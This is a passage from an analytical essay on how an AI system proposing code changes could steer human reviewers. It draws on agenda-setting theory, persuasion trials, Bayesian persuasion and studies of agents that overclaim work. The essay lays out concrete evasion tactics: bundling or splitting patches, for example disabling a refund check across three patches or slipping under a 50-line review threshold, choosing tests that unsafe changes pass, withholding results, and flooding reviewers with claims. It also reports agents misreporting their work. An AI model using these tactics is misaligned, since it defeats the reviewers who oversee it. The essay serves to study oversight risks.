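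Bundling is more powerful against a committee. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a setter who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against whatever was last approved. They prove that with enough rounds the setter gets her favourite outcome, even if the voters look ahead, provided that for every other outcome there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. This condition usually fails when a decision has one or two dimensions and almost always holds when it has three or more. A setter can therefore gain by tying a narrow decision to other issues, including settled ones.

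Their opening example works just as well with three engineers who vote on four configurations of the shop's software. The shop currently uses Z, and the AI system prefers W, then X, then Y.

| Engineer | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ana | Z, W, X, Y |
| Ben | X, Y, Z, W |
| Cara | Y, Z, W, X |

The system first proposes replacing Z with Y, and Ben and Cara vote for it. It then proposes X, which Ana and Ben prefer to Y. Finally it proposes W, which Ana and Cara prefer to X. A majority approves each step, yet all three engineers prefer Z to W. Looking ahead doesn't help them if they know there will be exactly three votes. Rejecting Y in the first round would eventually lead to X, not Z, and Ana and Cara prefer W to X.

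An engineer who approves changes alone is safe from this trap, because she would have to see each step as an improvement. The same is true of a team in which every member has a veto. The setter also has much less power if the voters can reopen a decision without limit, according to earlier work that Ali and colleagues cite. The theorem therefore fits a vote with a deadline, such as one on the settings for Friday's release, better than it fits a queue that never closes.

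Splitting, the opposite of bundling, hides a harm that appears only when the pieces are combined. For example, a system could use three patches to disable a check on large refunds for most of the night. The first moves the check into a separate function. The second, two weeks later, adds a switch that turns the function off during maintenance. The third extends "maintenance" to cover most of the night. An engineer could reasonably approve each patch, though she would have rejected a single patch that removed the check overnight. Splitting can also exploit review thresholds. If patches under 50 lines skip review, a system can submit a 400-line change as nine small patches. The size of a proposal may also affect how closely people examine it, since they reject whole plans and single commands at different rates.

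The setter model led to the opposite conclusion about small steps, but it assumed that reviewers knew where they stood on the scale at every step. Splitting a large change into small proposals helps the AI when reviewers lose track of the total change. Comparing the whole system with the previous month's version every month would help them keep track of it.

### When reviewers ask for something else

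One objection is that reviewers aren't limited to the proposals they're shown. The engineer can send a patch back and request another approach, or write her own patch. Some tools include an option for this. According to jianliao's *Structured Input Showdown*, the coding tool Claude Code offers at most four options per question but always adds "Other".

Users can sharply reduce biased recommendations by asking an AI system to compare the options first. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants whose instructions hinted that they should favour a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Ten openly available models recommended it 46.9% of the time on average. When the user's message first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. The request was only about thirty tokens long, or roughly two dozen words, but the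 researchers who wrote it already knew what to be suspicious of.

Reviewers will ask for other proposals when the ones they see look bad, or when they already have an alternative in mind. They have little reason to ask when the proposals they see are acceptable and they've never heard of the missing one. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, readers almost never noticed which books the chatbot had put first, so they had no obvious reason to ask for a different order.

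Asking for alternatives also takes work. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) separates the effort of explaining what you want from the effort of evaluating what comes back. In the shop, requesting one alternative to every patch would double the reading and require a second full-time engineer, while requesting one for every tenth patch would add about 17 hours a month.

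The setter model shows roughly how the effort of amending a proposal affects the outcome. If reviewers dislike working out an amendment as much as missing their ideal of 0.3 by 0.1, they will accept 0.4 to avoid the effort, so the system can safely propose it. If amending takes no effort, the system gets 0.3, and if reviewers dislike amending at least as much as a miss of 0.3, the system gets the full 0.6. The right to ask for an amendment therefore limits agenda control less when asking takes more effort.

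A system can also control the conversation in which people explain what they want. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated 40 shopping cases in which an assistant asked a question before an AI model chose a product. The model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question, and in 70% after a question designed to bring out needs that the product met. All 12 of the changed choices were worse for the simulated shopper. An engineer who asks a system for alternatives and gets the reply "Do you care more about speed or about compatibility?" may be steered in a similar way.

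She would do better to get alternatives from another source. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, competition between proposals brings the outcome back to the median voter's choice. A second AI system could supply competing proposals if it doesn't overlook the same options, but a second coding agent that also never suggests Express wouldn't help. A colleague who spends an hour a week looking for problems the system hasn't raised would be slower but more independent.

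## Arguing for a proposal

The system argues for every patch in the shop's queue, describing what the patch does, why it can't wait and why it is better than the obvious alternative. This argument could sway the engineer even if she saw every option and had picked the problem herself. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a more dramatic version of this worry, in which an AI that can't yet act in the world convinces people to act for it.

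### Advocacy, persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. Honest advocacy is persuasion on behalf of one side: the advocate makes the best case the facts allow, states nothing false, and gives up if the facts turn out to be clearly against it. (A barrister does everything on this list except give up.)

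A system that makes up a security hole to get its patch approved is plainly manipulating the engineer. It is harder to say whether a system is manipulating the engineer when it chooses at random which proposal to argue for. Suppose the shop could either update its payments library or replace it with a competing one, and a competent engineer could defend either choice. The system flips a coin, gets "update", and makes the strongest case it can for updating, using only true claims. The engineer checks two of the claims and approves the update.

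Nothing she read was false and she could have rejected any of it, so by Simon's definition the system persuaded her. But she probably also treated the recommendation itself as evidence. A colleague who recommends updating has usually compared the two libraries and found the update better. The system made no such comparison, and its case is misleading because it lets her assume otherwise. If she learned about the coin flip, the claims about the library would be as strong as before, but she would no longer count the recommendation as evidence. Her false assumption does little damage if she weighs the arguments one by one. If she mostly goes along with whatever the system favours, however, the coin flip determined the decision, and checking facts won't reveal that.

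An AI that secretly argues for one option does more damage when that option is the worse one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular inferior option and none for the best one. These advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

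Some of those inferior options were products that didn't exist, so this was manipulation. Giving an adviser a set of established influence tactics didn't reliably increase the effect. The hidden aim was enough to produce it, so a reviewer who watches only for pushy language could miss most of the problem. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a few participants suspected an ulterior motive.

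An advocate can also pick true reasons to suit the listener. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, wrote replies to everyday dilemmas in which the same value could support either decision. A parent who puts family first might hear that refusing a promotion leaves more time for the children, or that accepting it will help pay for their care. When 121 people chose which adviser they would ask, their most common choice (40%) was the one that used their own values to argue for the decision those values seemed to oppose. They were only choosing an adviser, so this doesn't show that such arguments change minds. The replies do show that an appeal to someone's values is weak evidence for a decision, since the same values can support the opposite one. An engineer who cares about security can't conclude much from a patch description that is all about security, because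 the system could probably have written an equally security-minded case for the rival patch.

### A trial with real analysts

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a trial very close to the coin-flip case. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with a coding agent whose preferences had been secretly set by a coin flip. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial was motivated by the common assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

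The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory programme. About 40% of members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to roll the programme out or discontinue it, and its threshold was a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. It didn't define productivity. Each analyst therefore faced four analytical decisions before making a recommendation, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

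| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time | Comparing levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
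| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each of the five decisions, a separate coin flip determined which option it would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent's hidden instructions also told it to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. So the agent was an honest advocate in the sense above, except that the analysts didn't know it was arguing for a side.

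A coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent favoured, so the assignment had no connection with the analyst's views or skill. The researchers could therefore compare analysts whose agent favoured option A with those whose agent favoured option B, and attribute any difference beyond chance to the agent.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The flip rate was 72 percentage points, which describes the same behaviour. If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time whichever side it takes, they choose option A 86% of the time when the agent favours A and 14% of the time when it favours B, a difference of 72 points.

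Most of this influence probably came from the agent supplying a view where the analyst had none, rather than changing one the analyst already held. Cornelißen reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or plan proposed tends to shape the rest of a discussion.

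But the agent also moved analysts who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time, and its disagreement made a switch 53 percentage points more likely than its agreement did. This is striking because the analysts were trained to defend their views. The honest arguments may have been good ones, and a reasonable person sometimes switches between two defensible options after hearing a new consideration. But it seems less reasonable that the analysts' conclusions depended so heavily on which half of the considerations they heard.

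Participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't forgotten what they did. Nobody guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and those who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

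Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the agent persuaded the analysts or the analysts just went along with it. Either way, written reasons are poor evidence of who made a decision. If the shop's team added the engineer's reasons to its log, they might consist largely of sentences from the system's descriptions, and she might sincerely believe them all.

### How small choices settle a large one

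The coin flip for the recommendation had a much weaker effect. It changed the chance of recommending a rollout by 17 points, which was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support, and that effect was 23 points (p = 0.110). The trial was less able to detect effects on the recommendation because each analyst made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions.

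By deferring to the agent on technicalities, the analysts seem to have given it influence over the real decision too. Among analysts who recommended either a rollout or discontinuing, the agent's assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions alone predicted the recommendation 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. An analyst who let the agent choose the measure and the method therefore often let it determine whether her estimate would fall above or below the threshold.

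Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the estimate starts at 3.5%, each of the four choices moves it up or down by one point, and the coin toss makes the higher option the preferred one all four times. An analyst who follows each preference 86% of the time will get an estimate of 5.5% or more about 90% of the time, and one of 1.5% or less about 1% of the time. If she made each choice with even odds, she would get 5.5% or more only 31% of the time. The agent can produce this difference without mentioning the recommendation.

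By the time the agent comments on the recommendation, it has little left to influence. An analyst with an estimate of 5.5% has good reason to recommend a rollout, so an agent that now favours discontinuing has to argue against the analyst's own figures.

The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the team will exempt library updates from review if fewer than 1% of them cause harm, and asks the system to help calculate the rate. The result depends on whether a bug that staff fixed within an hour counts as harm, whether an update that breaks two things counts once or twice, and which patch is to blame when two fail only in combination. The engineer could accept the system's reasonable suggestion on each point and get a rate of 0.5%, when equally reasonable answers would have given 2%. She might have resisted a direct argument for the exemption, but here she only has to compare a number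 with a rule, and a colleague who checks her work won't find a mistake.

The prediction of 82% needs some caution. It comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers hadn't committed to as a main test, and it covers at most 50 people. The mechanism is more certain than the number, because it follows from arithmetic once analysts adopt most of the agent's preferences and the choices are large compared with the threshold.

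### Limits of the trial

Both options were defensible in every decision, so the analysts lost little by deferring to the agent. The 86% figure is therefore not an error rate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was close to 1, so the agent's real authority did little harm. A busy analyst who sees two acceptable methods, and an agent ready to run one of them, may sensibly let it go ahead. The trial can't show how often the same people would accept a bad proposal.

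Some evidence suggests that expertise helps more when the AI's work contains mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. In the coin-flip trial, by contrast, how far analysts followed the agent did not reliably depend on their experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people notice mistakes, and a defensible option contains none. The trial's 50 participants were also too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

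The sample was skilled, if not uniformly senior. The analysts passed a test on causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, but nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. They knew the methods and not the farming. The shop's engineer has years of experience with her own software, which should give her more opinions of her own to start with. (Although, at 60%, having an opinion was limited protection.)

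Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan late, after the first 17 participants had begun. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't choose, after seeing the results, whichever analysis looks best. The delay matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it matters more for the results near the threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers also told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent's instructions don't do. Without that instruction, it might have presented the options more evenly. But in a separate check, an agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so its ordinary leanings were very consistent, even if it might not have argued for them as hard. The coin toss at least gave different analysts different preferences. If every team uses the same model with the same leanings, their analyses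 could agree for that reason alone, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Having analysts work without the agent would be an unattractive remedy. Eleven other professionals did the task without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. These eleven chose to work without AI rather than being randomly assigned to do so, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or effort, but the gap is still wide enough to weigh against giving up the agent. The researchers instead suggest changes such as having agents argue for both options.

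### How persuasive AI is in larger trials

One trial with 50 analysts is limited evidence. Research on political persuasion has involved tens of thousands of people, but it usually measures agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 points on that scale means that average agreement rose by 10 points, which isn't comparable with a flip rate of 10.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, each with instructions to argue for a particular position. The average setup moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9, and by 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. They also measured what made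 a difference:

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies each time (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
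| Tailoring the case to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each person helped only a little, which is reassuring, since many people had worried that AI would exploit what it knows about them. The large gain from using facts is harder to classify, because the most effective technique looks like good practice. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw people out with sympathetic questions, worked less well than just telling them to be persuasive.

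A patch description is more like the 200-word message than a conversation. Such messages had a smaller effect than conversations, but still a substantial one of roughly 7 points. An engineer who asks the system questions about the patch starts a conversation, which may teach her more but also gives the system another chance to convince her.

A year later, the best models were more persuasive than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people who were competing for cash prizes. AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap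 only slightly.

Slowing the AI down closed the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, that number explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This fits the idea that AI persuades by making many claims, though the researchers can't say why that works. Each claim may add a little, having more claims may raise the odds that one suits the listener, or the number alone may make a case look strong.

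This challenges Simon's definition of persuasion, because a reader who could in principle inspect and reject each of 37 claims can't do so in a 14-minute conversation. The shop's engineer has ten minutes per patch, so a long description could get a patch approved because she ran out of time to doubt it, even if every sentence were true. No individual claim would be manipulative, but a system that added claims so that she would run out of time would be bypassing her judgement.

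### Whether accuracy suffers

In the 2025 trials, 81% of the persuasive models' claims passed a fact-check, but the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

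The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model under pressure to supply many facts may run out of accurate ones. Listeners were no safeguard, because in the 2026 trials, whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's information was wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

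Instructions to be accurate can help a great deal. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated those arguing for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make that case.

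An honesty rule limits a system that argues for a false claim, because few true arguments support it. The rule does much less when both sides have good true arguments. The analysts' agent reached a flip rate of 72 points even though it was instructed to be honest. Many decisions in a software queue have good arguments on both sides, including which library to adopt, how to split a database table and whether a small risk is worth taking. Requiring every statement in a patch description to be true is sensible and would prevent some bad approvals, but it would barely reduce this sort of influence.

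The shop has one advantage over these experiments in that an engineer can test some claims herself. She can rerun a test suite, for example, though she can't easily check a claim that the vendor will probably drop support for the old library next year.

### How long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to action

Much of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

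This decay matters a lot for an election but less for a review queue, because the engineer has to stay convinced only until she clicks "approve". The patch stays in place after she has forgotten the argument for it, as does an edit to the settings file that exempts a class of changes from review.

Getting people into the conversation is the bigger obstacle to political persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In a comparison group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effects were 1 and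 21 percentage points.

The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it. The estimated effect was still small, at 0.068 standard deviations, among those who did receive an argument, so rarity doesn't fully explain the weak overall effect. A passing remark in a conversation about something else persuades less than a sustained argument. People also noticed the attempt. They rated this chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it.

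Neither obstacle is likely to protect the shop's engineer much. Her job is to read the system's case for each patch, so the system gets a thousand chances a month to persuade her, and each argument is about the very thing she has to decide. She also expects a proposal to come with an argument in its favour, whereas a chatbot that brings up basic income during a conversation about household bills may look odd. Still, an effect of only 0.034 standard deviations is a good reason not to assume that an AI system can persuade a reviewer of any idea it likes. A patch description that also argued for giving the system more freedom would probably do little to change her mind and might annoy her.

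Changing someone's opinion doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that instructing an AI to supply information about an issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst ways to get people to act, for example by signing a petition. AI can still get people to act. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate to charity from a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

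Approving a patch takes one click and is already the engineer's job, so the choice experiments are probably a better guide to it than the petitions. These experiments include the analysts' trial and an e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a chatbot argued for sponsored books. Participants could later keep the book they had chosen or take cash, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as those it hadn't tried to persuade.

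Winning permission to act without approval may be harder than winning approval for one action. Park and colleagues also asked their participants which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants chose none of them 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. These were hypothetical choices about personal dilemmas, but they suggest that an engineer who is repeatedly convinced by the system's arguments for individual patches may still refuse when it argues for installing patches without her approval.

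## Selecting the evidence behind a proposal

An engineer who distrusts a persuasive patch description can look at the test results instead, but in the shop the system usually ran those tests itself. It decided what to test, how often, and which results to mention. It can therefore mislead her through selective reporting, which means showing some true evidence and leaving out, or never gathering, other evidence.

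Suppose the system has written a patch that makes refunds faster, and the patch contains a bug. The test results in the description could mislead the engineer in four ways:

1. False report: the system writes that the refund test passed, when it failed or never ran.
2. Omitted result: the system runs the refund test ten times and reports only that it passed. Even if the bug makes the test fail four times in five, there is an 89% chance of at least one pass in ten runs.
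3. Test chosen for its likely outcome: the system tests only small refunds, because the bug is more likely to show up in large ones, and truthfully reports that the test passed.
4. Test never run: nobody tests refunds at all, and the description covers only speed.

The engineer would probably discover a false report or a hidden failure by rerunning the refund test herself. Rerunning the small-refund test would only confirm that it passes. If nobody tested refunds, she has nothing to rerun, and the system may never have considered refunds rather than hidden a problem with them.

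### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that the choice of test can be enough to sway a reviewer, even when she knows exactly how the test works and always sees its result.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

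Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 70% of defendants are innocent. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an imperfect investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when the investigation points to guilt, she puts the chance of guilt at 30 in 60, which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

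No investigation could get the prosecutor more than 60 convictions, because the judge convicts a group of defendants only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty.

### The same test applied to proposals

Suppose an AI system makes 100 proposals, of which 30 are safe. The reviewer approves a proposal if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. To get as many approvals as possible, the system chooses a test that all 30 safe proposals pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones.

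| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Pass the test | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail the test | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A proposal passes with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a proposal that passes is safe with probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The reviewer therefore approves all 60 proposals that pass, and half of them are unsafe.

Real test suites can easily work like this. If 40 of the unsafe proposals break ordinary card payments and the other 30 break only refunds, a suite that covers payments thoroughly and omits refunds gives exactly these results.

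Such a test doesn't make the reviewer's decisions more accurate. Without it, she would reject every proposal and be right 70 times out of 100. She is also right 70 times when she uses it, correctly approving 30 safe proposals and rejecting 40 unsafe ones.

The result rests on several assumptions. The reviewer knows the test's design, including how often unsafe proposals pass. The system can't hide or alter a result once it exists. Both sides start from the same figure of 30%, and the reviewer approves when she is exactly undecided. (If she didn't, the system could win her over by letting through very slightly fewer unsafe proposals.)

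A reviewer who doesn't know the design is worse off. If she assumes that a pass means a patch is safe, she approves the same 60 proposals without the doubt that might have led her to look further. The system could then use an even weaker test.

She would do better to insist on a higher standard. If she approved only when at least 90% of passing proposals were safe, at most 33 could pass, and about 3 of those would be unsafe. The system would have to choose a much better test. But she would have to reject proposals she believed were 80% likely to be safe, which is hard to keep doing when the queue is long.

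In the shop's queue, 980 of every 1,000 changes are harmless, so an engineer who approved any change that was more likely than not to be harmless wouldn't need a test. But the damage from one harmful change can far outweigh the benefit of one good change. Suppose she therefore requires that at least 99% of the changes that pass a test be harmless. A system optimizing for approvals could meet that requirement by choosing a test that passes all 980 harmless changes and nearly 10 of the 20 harmful ones.

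### When silence counts against a proposal

Older work in economics reaches a much more comforting conclusion for cases in which the evidence already exists and its owner decides whether to show it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who may withhold information about his product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument that year.

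Suppose every patch has a safety score between 0 and 100, evenly spread, and the system can show or withhold each score. If the engineer assumed that a withheld score was 50, the average, the system would show every score above 50. The withheld scores would then average only 25, and she would lower her estimate to 25. The system would now gain by showing every score above 25 as well, so the withheld scores would average 12.5, and so on. In the end the system would withhold only the very lowest scores. Economists call this unravelling. It forces full disclosure without any rule that requires it, provided that the engineer is suspicious enough and the system can't fake a score. Glode et al. (2018) note that economists often assume that others can verify disclosures afterwards.

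The argument fails if the engineer can't tell whether a score exists. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, a seller with bad news can then look like one with no news. A 1985 model by Dye builds on this possibility.

The same example shows how much this can hide. Let q be the share of patches that nobody has tested, and let x be the score, as a fraction of 100, below which the system stays silent. A patch that scores exactly x must do equally well either way, so x has to equal the average quality of all silent patches:

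x = [q × ½ + (1 − q)x × x/2] / [q + (1 − q)x]

If a fraction q of patches is untested, the system hides every score below x = √q / (1 + √q) of the maximum. When half of all patches are untested, it hides every score below 41 out of 100, and the engineer sensibly treats a patch with no reported score as though it had scored 41. This greatly benefits a patch that scored 5. When only a tenth are untested, the system still hides scores below 24.

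Dye's case best fits an AI system that runs tests in its own workspace and writes its own descriptions. If a description doesn't mention refunds, the engineer can't tell whether the refund test failed or never ran. If every test were automatically recorded in a log that the system can't edit and the engineer reads, the system could no longer hide a result. It could still choose what to test, which is the problem Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, and even a perfect log would contain nothing about tests that nobody ran.

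When a test takes only a few seconds, a missing result should be more suspicious, because "we didn't get round to it" is a poor excuse. If only 1% of patches were untested, the system could hide only scores below 9. But a busy engineer may not notice that a refund test is missing, and AI agents leave out enough of their work to keep the excuse believable.

### Error, habit or strategy

In these models, someone selects the evidence on purpose. An AI system could produce an equally slanted report by accident, perhaps because it misread a log or mixed up two runs. It could also do so out of habit, because its training text includes many research papers and patch descriptions in which people tend to begin with what worked. Or it could select evidence strategically, for the effect on the reviewer.

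In principle, the pattern of the slant can help distinguish these explanations. Accidental errors should make a proposal look worse about as often as they make it look better. A habit would favour the proposal to about the same degree regardless of what depended on approval or whether anyone could see the log. If the selection is strategic, the slant should change with both. However, training also rewards models for certain outputs, which could teach them to write favourable reports even if people never wrote any.

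### Reports of work that agents didn't do

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service. The tools worked, and every set was small enough for the models to handle. The researchers planted defects in the files and used the transcripts to check which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

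The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of those runs, it falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%, failed to mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming without reference to intent, so these figures don't distinguish error from strategy. The study also didn't count cases in which an agent read every file but reported reading fewer, which would show whether mistakes go both ways. It suggests two explanations, both involving training. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked complete because they couldn't tell which ones were. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they claimed, so nothing taught them to distinguish doing the work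 from claiming to have done it. Either would produce a habit that came from rewards rather than from human writing.

Agents also misreport ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or unsupported. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected, 69% overstated success.

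In one of these sessions, an agent tried to fix a missing database table and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the change but seems to have misjudged its effect, so this looks like an error. The 69% figure doesn't show that such errors usually favour the agent, because users have much less reason to object when an agent undersells its work than when a supposed fix fails.

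Research papers by AI agents have similar problems. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which an AI judge had failed 114 of 135 papers on integrity. They checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers against the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The judge almost never found overt cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code. In a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge passed twice as many as the first, so the failure rate depends heavily on which judge is used.

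A misplaced number could be an accident or a substitution that makes the result look better. Checking whether the wrong numbers are usually more favorable than the right ones could help distinguish the two. Searching the files for a number does little to catch misplaced ones, because that check accepted 87% to 95% of them.

Fabrication happens, but omission seems to be more common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark whose creators found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers eight models and 100 research tasks, counts 625 cases of overclaiming, 498 of omitted limitations, and 125 of invented results.

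Some omissions may come from how agents pass information along. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which agents wrote their papers from summary files without going back to the raw logs. The papers focused on encouraging headline results and ignored basic failures. A failure left out of the summary would be missing from the paper even if the agent writing the paper wasn't trying to hide it.

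### Reporting only the best run

The clearest signs of deliberate selection come from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

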